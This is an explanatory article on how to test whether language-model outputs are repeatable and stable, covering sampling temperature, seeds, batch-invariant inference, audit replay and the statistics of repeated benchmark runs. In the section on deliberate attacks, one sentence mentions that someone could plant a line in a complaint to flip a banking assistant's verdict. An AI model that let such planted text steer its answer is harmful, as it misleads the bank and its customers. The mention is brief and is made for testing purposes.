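# Testing whether AI model outputs are stable and repeatable, and who should do it

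## What repeatability and stability mean for an AI model

A tester measures an AI model's repeatability by giving it the same task several times and checking how closely the outputs agree. To measure stability, the tester changes something that should not matter, such as the wording of the task, and checks how much the outputs change. Both tests suit any machine-learning system, but they matter most for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because these models can give two different answers to the same question within a minute.

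A bank, for example, might use such a model as an assistant for handling complaints. The bank's rules require staff to escalate certain complaints to a specialist team. A tester picks one complaint and asks the assistant 50 times whether staff must escalate it. It answers yes 46 times and no 4 times. Nothing the tester controls changes between runs, where a run is one execution of the model on one test item under recorded settings.

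The model mostly repeated its answer across the 50 runs. The bank also wants to know whether the answer would stay the same if the complaint were reworded, if someone else did the testing, or if the test were run next month. The 50 runs don't show this, because a model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. For example, it could answer yes 50 times out of 50 to "Must we escalate this?" and no 50 times out of 50 to "Does this need escalating?"

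### Where the four noes come from

A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step, the model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, therefore treat a model as a probability distribution over all the outputs it could produce, with each answer a single random draw. Developers include this randomness deliberately, partly because text generated without it tends to become repetitive, so four noes in 50 answers don't necessarily mean that anything has broken.

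The temperature setting controls how random each draw is. The model gives every token a raw score, z. The software divides that score by the temperature, T, and makes the token's probability proportional to exp(z/T). Suppose the assistant's whole answer is one token, "yes" or "no", and that at temperature 1 the probability of "yes" is 92%, or odds of 11.5 to 1. At temperature 0.5 the odds are squared, to about 132 to 1, and "no" appears roughly once in 133 runs. At temperature 2 the odds fall to their square root, about 3.4 to 1, which gives an expected 39 or so yeses in 50 runs. Dividing by zero is undefined, so at temperature 0 the software picks the most likely token, and the answer is always "yes". The same model can thus answer "yes" 50, 46 or 39 times in 50 runs at temperatures 0, 1 and 2, so a result reported without the temperature is incomplete.

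Real assistants usually write some reasoning before the verdict, which complicates the calculation. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so a small early difference can lead to a different conclusion. At temperature zero, the model takes the most likely token at each step, but the resulting text may not end in the verdict the model reaches most often when sampling, and could end in the "no" that appeared 4 times in 50.

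Testers cannot always choose the temperature. In *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026) report that OpenAI's and Google's developer interfaces allow temperatures from 0 to 2, with a default of 1. They kept the default because the public mostly uses the models that way. But Anthropic tells developers to omit temperature in its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, and Claude Opus 5 returns an error for any value other than the default. OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, also generally accept no sampling settings, according to a list that users compiled in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on the company's developer forum.

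The other control is the sampling seed. A computer calculates its "random" numbers from a starting number, the seed, so the same seed gives the same sequence. If the token probabilities are also the same, every draw comes out the same, even at a high temperature. OpenAI's developer guide *Advanced usage* says that outputs differ from request to request by default. In practice, a fixed seed may not prevent this, and OpenAI promises only a "best effort" to make outputs match. Microsoft warns customers that answers with the same seed still vary fairly often, and more so when the output is long. The probabilities can shift slightly with conditions on the server, such as which other requests it is processing. OpenAI may also be phasing out the seed. A user who asked *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* on its forum had found the parameter marked as deprecated in one interface and missing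 from the newer one.

A training seed, unlike a sampling seed, fixes the random choices made while developers build the model, such as the starting values of its internal weights and the order of its training examples. A new training seed therefore produces another model, whose probability of "yes" on this complaint might be 60%, while a new sampling seed produces another answer from the same model. Adel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a report from the UK's National Physical Laboratory, recommend using random seeds to replicate a whole machine-learning pipeline, including training. That advice helps a firm that trains its own models, but a bank that rents one has no access to the training seed.

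### Same tester, different tester, later date

Laboratories faced the same problem long before language models existed. The usual definitions come from *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023), the first part of ISO 5725, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Repeatability is how close results are when the same operator applies the same method to identical items, in the same place, with the same equipment, within a short time. Reproducibility is how close results are when different operators apply the same method to identical items in different places with different equipment. ISO treats the two as extremes, with a method's results varying least under repeatability conditions and most under reproducibility conditions.

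The bank's 50 runs, by one tester in one afternoon, measure repeatability. If a consultancy follows the same written procedure from its own offices and account, comparing the two sets of results measures reproducibility.

The conditions that must stay the same depend on the case. *Repeatability condition of measurement*, an entry in IUPAC's dictionary of chemistry terms, notes that a condition counts as a repeatability condition only relative to a specified set of conditions. For the assistant, a sensible set would cover the exact model version, the settings, the full prompt with any hidden instructions, and a fresh conversation for every run. Each run needs a fresh conversation because ISO's definition requires independent results. If the tester asks all 50 times in one long chat, the earlier answers are part of the input to the later ones.

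ISO 5725 also assumes that results fall on a continuous scale, such as a weight or a concentration, which yes-or-no results do not. Food microbiologists faced this problem when testing whether bacteria were present in samples. Langton, Chevennement and colleagues (2002), in *Analysing collaborative trials for qualitative microbiological methods*, proposed two replacement measures. Accordance is the probability that two results from the same laboratory match, and concordance is the probability that two results from different laboratories match. ISO later included both, among other methods, in *Statistical analysis for evaluating the precision of binary measurement methods* (2021).

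The bank's 50 runs form 1,225 possible pairs. Both answers are yes in 1,035 of them and no in 6, so the accordance is 1,041 out of 1,225, or 85%. The figures "92% yes" and "85% agreement" describe the same data, though they could be mistaken for separate findings. Suppose the consultancy's account has slightly different hidden instructions, and only 4 of its 50 runs give a yes. Its accordance is also 85%, yet a run by the bank and a run by the consultancy match in only 368 of 2,500 pairs, about 15%. Each tester alone would call the assistant fairly repeatable, and they would discover the disagreement only by comparing their results.

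The question about next month falls between ISO's extremes, in what measurement scientists call intermediate precision. *Repeatability/Reproducibility*, a teaching page from the French engineering school AgroParisTech, defines this as the same procedure in the same place over a long time, while things such as calibration and operators may change. A rented model adds a difficulty because its provider can alter it without changing its name. Drift is a change over time in the behaviour of a system that keeps its name. Tschisgale and Wulff point out that researchers who average many runs assume that all the runs come from one unchanging distribution. If the distribution changes during the test, more runs do not bring the average closer to any single true figure.

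When the bank repeats its test, the spread in the results comes almost entirely from the assistant, because counting yeses and noes introduces very little random error. Customers will therefore see the same variation in its answers. This differs from the laboratory case, where ISO attributes the spread between repeated measurements to unavoidable random error in the measuring.

### Rewording the question

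Psychologists have a similar pair of ideas that fits rewording better. Test-retest reliability is the degree to which a questionnaire gives the same result on a second occasion. Parallel-forms reliability is the degree to which two versions of a questionnaire, written to measure the same thing, agree. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, applied both ideas to language models. They offered models a choice between a sure payment and a gamble, put each version of the choice to a model 50 times, and called the consistency of the answers sampling stability. Then they changed details that shouldn't affect a real preference, for example by turning "50% chance" into "5 in 10 times", and called the consistency across versions perturbation stability.

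Consistent outputs when a prompt is rerun don't show that a model will stay consistent when the prompt is reworded. *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026), a set of tests of how well models judge their own confidence, found that some models gave byte-identical outputs across 40 reruns. The paper reports this as stability of the code and explicitly not as alternate-form reliability, because every rerun used the same text.

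Someone has to decide in advance which changes to the input should not affect the answer. Fixing a typing error in the complaint should not change it, but deleting the sentence in which the customer mentions a bereavement perhaps should. It is less clear whether a sentence saying that the customer has banked there for twenty years should matter, and only the bank's own rules can settle that. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) uses both kinds of change. Paraphrases and irrelevant additions check that the measurement stays the same, while omissions and contradictions check that it changes when the evidence does. An assistant that answers yes to every complaint would pass the paraphrase check but be useless. The same paper treats the scenario as its unit of analysis, however often the model repeats it, so fifty runs of the same complaint count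 as one complaint tested.

Researchers use "reproducibility" to mean different things. Dalla Pria and colleagues use it for agreement across rewordings, with no second tester involved. They put 15 questions about bird flu to GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash 30 times each, then did the same with five reworded versions of every question. Software turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and they scored how similar the lists were. Surprisingly, GPT-5 scored higher across rewordings than on plain repeats, probably because they averaged the 30 answers to each version before comparing versions. Averaging removes most of the run-to-run noise that the plain repeats still contain. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026), a textbook chapter, uses "reproducibility" to mean that the same model gives similar findings on new data.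 So a buyer who reads that a model is "reproducible" needs to ask what the tester held constant.

### Stable is not the same as correct

Suppose the bank asks two models, 50 times each, whether staff must escalate a complaint, and its rules say they must. Model A answers no in all 50 runs, so it is perfectly repeatable but always wrong. Model B answers yes in 46 runs, which makes it less repeatable but right 92% of the time. The bank could improve model B's results by running it several times and taking the majority answer, but doing this with model A would add expense and return the same wrong answer.

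ISO defines precision as how closely results agree with one another and trueness as how close their average comes to the true value. Accuracy covers both. The newest part of the ISO standard, *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2025), gives the method for estimating repeatability and reproducibility, while a different part covers how to estimate trueness.

*Large language models for post-publication peer review* (2026), a study of language models as judges of published research, reports results similar to those of models A and B. Its pilot ran each model ten times on fixed sets of 100 samples. On one task, Llama 3.3-70B gave the same answers in every run, for a kappa of 1 (kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce), but was right only 31% of the time. With the same style of prompt, GPT-4o-mini had a lower kappa of 0.92 but was right 42%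 of the time. Across all models and prompt styles, majority voting raised accuracy by less than 0.003 on average, and the study went on to use single runs.

Dalla Pria and colleagues argue that testers should establish whether a model is consistent before they assess its accuracy, since one answer from an erratic model is a poor guide to the rest. This is a fair reason to test consistency first, but it gives no reason to expect a consistent model to be accurate.

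Deliberate attacks require a different kind of test. A rewording test samples the typing errors and odd phrasings of ordinary customers, whereas an attacker will try thousands of phrasings to find one that changes the model's answer from yes to no. The assistant could pass every ordinary rewording test and still fail when someone plants a line in the complaint to change its answer.

People who test models disagree about whether an assistant like this one should give identical outputs every time, produce a known spread of outputs, or behave steadily when conditions change. A separate dispute, which arises under any of these standards, is whether the bank, the model's developer or an outside organisation should do the testing.

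## The case for making outputs identical every time

The strictest standard for the bank's assistant requires the same input to always produce the same output, word for word. Suppose the assistant told staff in March that they need not escalate a complaint, and in November the customer takes the bank to an ombudsman. If outputs repeat exactly, an investigator can enter the March complaint under the March settings and get the same "no". The investigator can then delete one sentence, run the complaint again, and know that any difference comes from the deletion. If outputs vary and the investigator gets a "yes" in November, it is hard to tell whether the assistant has changed since March or the March answer was one of the 4 noes in 50.

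*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of AI trading agents, says an auditor has to establish what the agent knew, who authorised the trade, and whether the same inputs would produce the same action again. *LLM Output Drift* (2025), a study of models in financial work, argues that firms must be able to reproduce AI-driven decisions months or years later, when a regulator examines them.

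Exact repetition would also give the bank an easy way to notice changes. The bank could send the assistant the same question every morning, and a single altered word in the answer would show that something in the system had changed. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking which model a provider is really running, notes that with deterministic software a verifier needs only one rerun and an exact comparison. If outputs vary, the same check takes many runs and a statistical test. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers using exact replication to check whether countries keep to agreements on AI. It lists six obstacles, proposes a way to address each, and concludes that exact replication is feasible.

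Aviation provides a precedent in DO-178C, the standard that developers of airborne software follow to get it certified. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains that the standard assumes a given input always produces the same output, which a tester can then compare with the specified behaviour. A report from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, adds that safety-critical flight systems must also respond within guaranteed times.

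### Why temperature zero falls short

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but the text still often varies between runs because of the way computers add.

A computer keeps only a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. Many language models run in BF16, a 16-bit number format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043. Adding 1 makes 1.0043, which is closer to 1.0078 than to 1, so it stores 1.0078. If it adds 1 and 0.0016 first, the result rounds to 1, and adding 0.0027 rounds to 1 again.

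A language model adds up long lists of numbers many times for every token, and the order of addition depends on the batch, the group of requests that the server processes together. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with four numbers, a, b, c and d, and a chip with two processors. When a request is alone, the software splits its sum so that both processors have work. One computes a + b, the other computes c + d, and the software adds the results. When four requests arrive together, there are enough for each processor to handle whole requests, so one processor adds a, b, c and d from left to right. Both methods are valid, but rounding can make the totals differ in their last digits.

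The size of the batch depends on how many requests other people send. A server adds new requests and removes finished ones between tokens, so the batch containing the bank's complaint may change many times during a single answer. The bank can neither see nor control the number of other requests. That number affects only the rounding, and the text of those requests doesn't get into the answer.

Most of the time, a rounding error makes no difference. If "yes" has a probability of 92%, the error won't turn it into "no". But a long answer involves hundreds or thousands of choices, and some of them are close. Yuan and colleagues give an example from two answers to the same question. In one, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. At temperature zero the model always picks the most probable word, so the two answers continued with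 different words, and the text after that could differ greatly.

### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, contains the best-known measurement of this effect. The company's researchers gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. The accordance, the chance that two answers match, was therefore below 8%.

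All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. They diverged at the 103rd token, where 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of New York City. A tester would call the model stable if they checked only the birthplace, but erratic if they compared whole texts.

Thinking Machines Lab reports that multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the type of chip that runs these models, gives identical results each time. Engineers had usually blamed GPUs for varying outputs, on the theory that a GPU's many parallel processors finish, and so add their numbers, in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab quotes a sentence from Yuan and colleagues as an example of this explanation. A server that receives exactly the same set of requests would return the same answers,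 but for any one user, the set of requests keeps changing.

The company's remedy is batch invariance: the server adds up a request's numbers in the same order however many other requests it is handling. Its engineers rewrote the three operations that sum long lists, which are normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention. In attention, the step that relates each token to the earlier ones, ordinary software might divide 1,000 earlier tokens into four blocks of 250, then use a different number of blocks when the load changes. The new version always divides them into three blocks of 256 and one of 232. With the rewritten code, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

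Factors other than batch size can also make outputs vary. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) reports that an identical rerun on Nvidia's GH200 chips matched the original at only 30% of positions. It traces the problem to one attention library, and reruns matched completely with that library switched off. *Vosti* (2026) argues that determinism has to hold across the whole serving system. A server may process a long prompt in pieces or reuse stored work from an earlier request, and even perfectly consistent arithmetic can't guarantee identical outputs if the rest of the system gives it different inputs.

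None of this variation is inherent in computing. *Apple Neural Engine* (2026) reports that the AI processor in Apple's M1 chip gives a calculation the same result, to the last bit, whether the calculation runs alone or at any position in a batch of sixteen. Those tests covered individual calculations and small programs, whose outputs are much easier to keep identical than those of a large model on a busy server.

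### Different GPUs and number formats

Suppose the bank and its consultancy run the same open-weight model on their own machines. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (NeurIPS 2025), Yuan and colleagues tested how much such differences in equipment matter. They ran four models at temperature zero on 12 set-ups, combining two types of Nvidia GPU (the L40S and the A100), two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests.

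The effect was largest for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. The length of its answer to a given problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. The study's abstract gives these figures as "up to 9% variation" and a 9,000-token difference, which a reader could mistake for the wider gap between the best and worst set-ups. Qwen2.5-7B, a similar-sized model that doesn't produce long reasoning, had standard deviations of only 1.7 points and 211 tokens.

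The 9-point standard deviation amounts to fewer than three problems, because the AIME set has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, a much larger set, the same reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 1 point, even though over 90% of its answers diverged somewhere in the text. Averaging over many problems hides most of the instability in individual answers. This helps someone comparing two models, but not a customer with a complaint about a single answer.

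Switching to FP32, a 32-bit format that keeps more digits, nearly solved the problem. The reasoning model's AIME accuracy no longer varied, and only 2.2% of its MATH500 answers diverged. The order of addition still changes in FP32, but the rounding errors are so small that they rarely change which token has the highest probability. But FP32 doubles both memory use and running time, so Yuan and colleagues built LayerCast, which stores the model in 16 bits and converts each part to 32 bits just before using it. LayerCast uses 34% less memory than full FP32 and keeps the share of diverging answers below 3.4%.

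Exact matching across different types of GPU remains difficult. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service that audits AI outputs by regenerating them on carefully controlled machines. Outputs matched 100% of the time on the same type of GPU, even on different hosts, but never between an A100 and the newer H100.

### What identical outputs cost

An operator can now turn on batch invariance with a single setting in vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. The feature is still in beta, according to the vLLM documentation page *Batch Invariance*. It works on Nvidia GPUs with compute capability 8.0 or higher (the A100 generation onwards), on three families of AMD Instinct GPU, and on Intel XPUs with the Triton software. The developers have tested it on models including DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3, gpt-oss and many versions of Qwen. Their example uses a temperature of 0.7, because a fixed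 sampling seed is enough to make outputs repeatable once batch invariance keeps the probabilities the same.

The deterministic setting slows the server down. When Thinking Machines Lab asked a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, for 1,000 short answers on one GPU, ordinary vLLM took 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds and an improved one took 42. SGLang, another serving program, built on the company's code, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts its overhead at about 34%.

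Later measurements often showed larger slowdowns. Zhao and colleagues found that vLLM's batch-invariant mode cut throughput, the amount of text a server produces per second, by up to 74%. In *Detent* (November 2026), Xin, Feng and colleagues found that the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard modes, with the largest slowdowns on overloaded servers. Other users' requests can slow down too. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server with ten ordinary requests in progress. When one request that needs determinism joins them, the whole batch has to go through the slower code, and throughput falls by 56%.

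Engineers have found faster methods. Zhao and colleagues process each prompt on its own, then fill every batch up to the same size with dummy entries while the model generates text. This keeps the order of addition the same while still using most of the usual fast code. Their system produced 15% to 324% more text per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode, though it wastes a lot of computation when only a few requests are active. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast routines are already batch-invariant, and that outputs vary because the software picks a different routine when the batch changes. They fix the few values that determine this choice. Their system takes 4% to 17% longer per token than the standard modes.

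AI developers have their own reasons to want identical outputs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, describes batch-invariant code for both training and serving. The lab built it for debugging and consistent training, and says it adds little overhead. Small numerical mismatches can ruin a training run. When Xin and colleagues trained a small model by reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its own answers, its average score fell from 0.733 to 0.436 with standard software but rose to 0.843 with their deterministic software.

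If the *Detent* figures hold up on other systems, speed is no longer a strong objection. A bank could easily accept a delay of 4% to 17% on decisions about complaints. The benefit is less clear. Xin and colleagues ran 1,319 school mathematics problems through standard SGLang at three levels of load. For one model, the text changed on 790 problems, but the final answer changed on only 33, and accuracy stayed at about 94% throughout. For the bank, making outputs identical would mostly remove differences in wording, along with a change of answer in about 2.5% of cases.

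### Customers of a hosted model

Only whoever runs the server can apply these remedies. A bank that rents a model over the internet can't choose the GPU, the number format or the batch, and the tools it does get are weak. OpenAI returns a code called the system fingerprint with each answer and tells customers that outputs may differ if the fingerprint has changed. The variation Microsoft warns of can occur even when the fingerprint is unchanged.

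Some customers may think they are using temperature zero when they aren't. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models from many companies, tells users of Claude Sonnet 5 that any temperature they set is ignored, though the request still succeeds. A tester could therefore record "temperature 0" in good faith and be wrong. In the experiments in *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026), the logs listed a temperature of zero for the Claude models, but the software had never sent them a temperature.

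The bank could instead run an open-weight model on its own machines with batch invariance switched on. To replay a decision years later, it would have to keep the same model, software version and type of GPU, because the guarantees from Zhao and colleagues and from Xin and colleagues don't extend to different hardware. The provider could also keep the old system and replay the decision itself, but then the bank would have to trust the provider. *DiFR*, by contrast, develops checks that tolerate small numerical differences, since real providers use a mixture of GPUs and software.

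### What a perfect replay leaves open

Replaying a decision is harder when the system is an agent, a model that works through a task in several steps using tools. Khatchadourian tested agents on invented financial cases. In one set of 50, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three runs on 84% of cases, but used its tools in the same order on only 26%. One case involved a trade with a negative price. All three runs decided to quarantine the record, but only one also called the tool for escalating the case to a person, a difference that an auditor comparing only the decisions would have missed.

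The agent's environment also has to be the same each time. If an agent made a disputed decision in March and testers rerun it in November, it will look up the customer's November balance. Saving the tools' old responses helps only partly, because the agent may make different requests the second time. Khatchadourian recommends that testers decide in advance how to handle such requests.

Some perfect scores mean very little. In the same experiments, a Granite 3.3 model repeated its decision in all eight runs on all 50 compliance cases, but it never used a tool to look anything up. The test software also recorded "investigate" whenever it couldn't find a valid decision in the output, so a model that wrote nonsense every time would have scored 100%.

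Making outputs identical for the same prompt doesn't keep them stable when the prompt is reworded, either. If "have" is a hundredth of a percentage point more probable than "know", batch invariance ensures that the model picks "have" every time it gets that exact text. But the probabilities are still just as close, and correcting a typing error in the prompt could easily make "know" more probable. Customers rarely send identical complaints, so this sensitivity to wording matters more to the bank than whether one complaint gets the same answer twice. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against deterministic output altogether, partly on the ground that it hides risks.

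The comparison with flight software has a similar weakness. DO-178C requires engineers to trace each part of the code to a written requirement, and assuming that the same input always produces the same output is useful because it lets them test whether the code meets that requirement. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* points out that nobody can trace a neural network this way, because its behaviour comes from its training data. Batch invariance would make the bank's assistant as repeatable as an autopilot, but it would not provide the link to a specification that makes repeatability so valuable in aviation.

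Supporters of exact repetition can reply that it was always meant for auditing and debugging, not as proof of quality. vLLM recommends its batch-invariant mode for debugging, training and testing, and doesn't suggest that it improves the answers. Thinking Machines Lab criticizes engineers who ignore small numerical errors because language models are random anyway, an attitude it calls "defeatism".

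This reply is convincing, and it also answers part of the objection about rewording. If the bank rewords a complaint and a deterministic assistant changes its answer, the rewording caused the change. With an ordinary assistant, the change might be due to chance, and the bank would need to run both versions many times to find out. Exact repetition therefore reduces the number of runs a rewording test needs, but the bank still has to do the test.

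Auditors may not need every output to match. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* proposes that they replay a sample of decisions, report how often the replays match, and use the records to explain any mismatches. Even Yuan and colleagues, who worked to make outputs repeatable, recommend FP32 mainly to researchers who run a test once at temperature zero. They advise anyone with enough computing power to sample many answers at a higher temperature and report the average with error bars.

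## The case for measuring the spread of outputs instead

Yuan and colleagues advise averaging many sampled answers. On this view, the bank's assistant has a probability of answering yes to a complaint rather than a single answer, and the purpose of the 50 runs is to estimate that probability. The 46 yeses and 4 noes give an estimate of 92%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 81% to 97%. A tester who wants to know the spread would report the four noes rather than try to get rid of them to make the outputs identical.

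A single run can't show whether a model would give the same answer nearly every time or reached it by luck. In *One Run Is Not Enough*, Ni, Evkaya and de Carvalho (2026) put 41 data-science questions to OpenAI's GPT-4o 100 times each, at temperature 1. On easy data-preparation questions, the results didn't vary at all. On hard questions about building predictive models, the runs split almost evenly between success and failure. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models may vary less, but checking that would also take repeated runs.

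### The argument that determinism hides behaviour

*Stochastic CHAOS*, the January 2026 paper that opposes deterministic output, takes this view furthest. It distinguishes three goals. Bitwise determinism means every output is identical. Distributional reproducibility means the different answers keep the same frequencies across seeds, hardware and server loads. Semantic stability means the meaning holds even when the words change. The paper accepts bitwise determinism for debugging, regression testing and some kinds of training, but argues that making it the general norm hides much of what a model can do, good and bad.

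The argument is right that testing only at temperature 0 can miss wrong answers. A tester who runs the bank's assistant only at that setting never sees it answer no. If the bank then runs the live assistant at temperature 1, about 8% of customers with that complaint get that wrong answer. A safety test can miss rare dangerous outputs in the same way. But the remedy is to test with the settings that customers will get. If the live assistant also runs at temperature 0, customers who send that exact text won't get a no either.

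The paper's experiments are meant to support a stronger claim, that a majority vote over several sampled answers does better than a single answer at temperature 0. One set uses four tasks from GLUE, a 2018 test of language understanding, with the original questions and several kinds of rewording. Each of 17 models answered once at temperature 0, then ten times at temperature 0.7 with a majority vote. On the reworded questions, GPT-4o kept 87% to 93% of its original accuracy with voting, depending on the task, and 75% to 84% with the single answer. In another set, models judged whether reviews and Reddit comments were positive or sarcastic, and a vote over 16 samples beat the single temperature-zero answer by 8 to 22 percentage points for most models.

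Both comparisons set ten or sixteen sampled answers against one greedy answer, and voting alone can produce large gains. By the paper's arithmetic, a model that is right on 60% of draws is right about 73% of the time when it takes the majority of nine. Voting also doesn't require an unpredictable server. With batch-invariant code, the bank could draw ten answers at temperature 0.7 from ten fixed seeds, count the votes, and get the same ten answers next week. The comparisons are therefore separate from the question of whether a server repeats itself exactly.

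The paper also seems unfinished. One graph of accuracy against the number of samples is labeled "placeholder". In the text, the gain on sentiment for LLaMA-3 8B appears to be about 20 points, but in a later figure it is about 6. For LLaMA-3 70B, one of the stronger models in the set, the gains peaked at about 5 points on sentiment and 10 on sarcasm. The better case for measuring spread comes from ordinary statistics.

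### Two kinds of accuracy

Suppose the bank tests its assistant on 100 complaints and the assistant gets 70% right. The bank might want to know how well the assistant handles those 100 complaints, or how well it would handle the thousands of similar ones customers will send next year. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) separate these questions in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in February as NIST AI 800-3. They define benchmark accuracy as performance on the fixed set of test items, and generalized accuracy as performance on all the items that might have been in the set. The two have the same best estimate, here 70%, but different margins of error.

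Both margins follow from a few steps. Let p_i be the probability that the assistant gets complaint i right on any one run. The result of one run then has a variance of p_i(1 − p_i). This is zero if the assistant is always right or always wrong, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the answer is a coin flip. Averaging k independent runs divides the variance by k. The score averages n complaints, so its variance is the sum of their variances divided by n². The standard error of benchmark accuracy is the square root:

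√( Σ p_i(1 − p_i) / (n²k) )

For generalized accuracy, the choice of complaints is a further source of chance, because another 100 might have been easier or harder. This adds the variance of p_i from complaint to complaint, σ², divided by n. If w stands for the average of p_i(1 − p_i), the standard error is:

√( (σ² + w/k) / n )

Extra runs reduce w/k but don't change σ². *Beyond the Singular* (2025) derives the same split and calls the two parts within-prompt and between-prompt variance.

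Now suppose the assistant always gets the same 60 of the 100 complaints right, always gets another 20 wrong, and has a 50% chance of getting each of the remaining 20 right. Its expected score is 70%. Only the last 20 complaints contribute to w, which is 20 × 0.25 / 100, or 0.05. The average of p_i² is 0.65, so σ² is 0.65 − 0.70², or 0.16.

| Test | Benchmark error | Generalized error |
|---|---|---|
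| 100 complaints, 1 run each | 2.2 points | 4.6 points |
| 100 complaints, 5 runs each | 1.0 point | 4.1 points |
| 500 complaints, 1 run each | 1.0 point | 2.0 points |

Increasing the number of runs per complaint from one to five cuts the benchmark error by more than half but barely changes the generalized error. Even with unlimited runs, the generalized error would stay at 4.0 points. If the bank uses the same 500 runs on 500 different complaints with the same mix of difficulty, the generalized error falls to 2.0 points.

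A tester with five runs of 100 complaints could easily mistake them for 500 independent results and report an error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or 2.0 points. That is twice the true benchmark error and half the true generalized error.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, found almost exactly this in real data. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems, under two prompts. The pooled interval was about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed set. On about 80% of the problems, a model passed all five runs or failed all five, like the 80 predictable complaints in the example. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the interval for new problems by only 14% for the typical model, and by 23% for the most variable one.

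Those percentages come from one set of problems at a temperature of 0.3. More answers would vary at higher temperatures or on a benchmark with more problems of medium difficulty. Repetition would be much more useful on the hard questions that Ni and colleagues asked.

The calculation also depends on the cost of writing test items. A run may cost a few pence, while a new complaint needs an expert to decide the right answer. Zhou and colleagues show that the best number of runs per item is √(w/σ²) × √(cost of an item / cost of a run). With the bank's figures, the best number is between five and six if a new complaint costs 100 times as much as a run, and one run is enough if they cost the same.

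Another reason to run every item at least twice is to estimate w. After a single run, the tester sees only whether each answer was right or wrong, and can't tell an item the model always gets right from one it gets right half the time. With two runs, the tester can estimate w by halving the share of complaints on which the runs disagree. In the example, they would disagree on about 10 of the 100 complaints, which gives the correct value of 0.05. Zhou and colleagues recommend doing a pilot of two or three runs for this purpose and spending the rest of the budget on new problems.

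Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, had earlier used a prediction interval to estimate where the score would fall if someone repeated a whole benchmark. This interval is √2 times as wide as the confidence interval for the average, because the repeat has its own random variation. At temperature 0 with a fixed seed, they rarely needed more than three repeats to narrow the interval to one percentage point. The method covers only benchmark accuracy, but repeated runs can reveal differences that a single score can't. Over 90 repeats on each service, GPT-3.5 averaged 83.3% through Microsoft's and 84.0% through OpenAI's, a small gap but too large to attribute to chance.

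### What NIST found with 22 models

Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions; BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks; and Global-MMLU Lite, which covers several languages. A graph of the GPQA-Diamond results in *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, shows that some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In each of these pairs, one model did better on the benchmark's questions, but there were too few questions to show that it would do better on others.

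The report recommends the generalized linear mixed model, a technique that other fields have used for years. In a typical version, the log-odds of a right answer equal the language model's ability minus the question's difficulty. A language model with an ability of 1.5 therefore has log-odds of 1, or a 73% chance, of correctly answering a question with a difficulty of 0.5. The technique is called "mixed" because the statistician estimates each ability as a fixed number but treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve. The technique gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than plain averaging did, with similar estimates of the accuracy. The extra precision comes from extra assumptions, such as the bell curve, that testers can only partly check.

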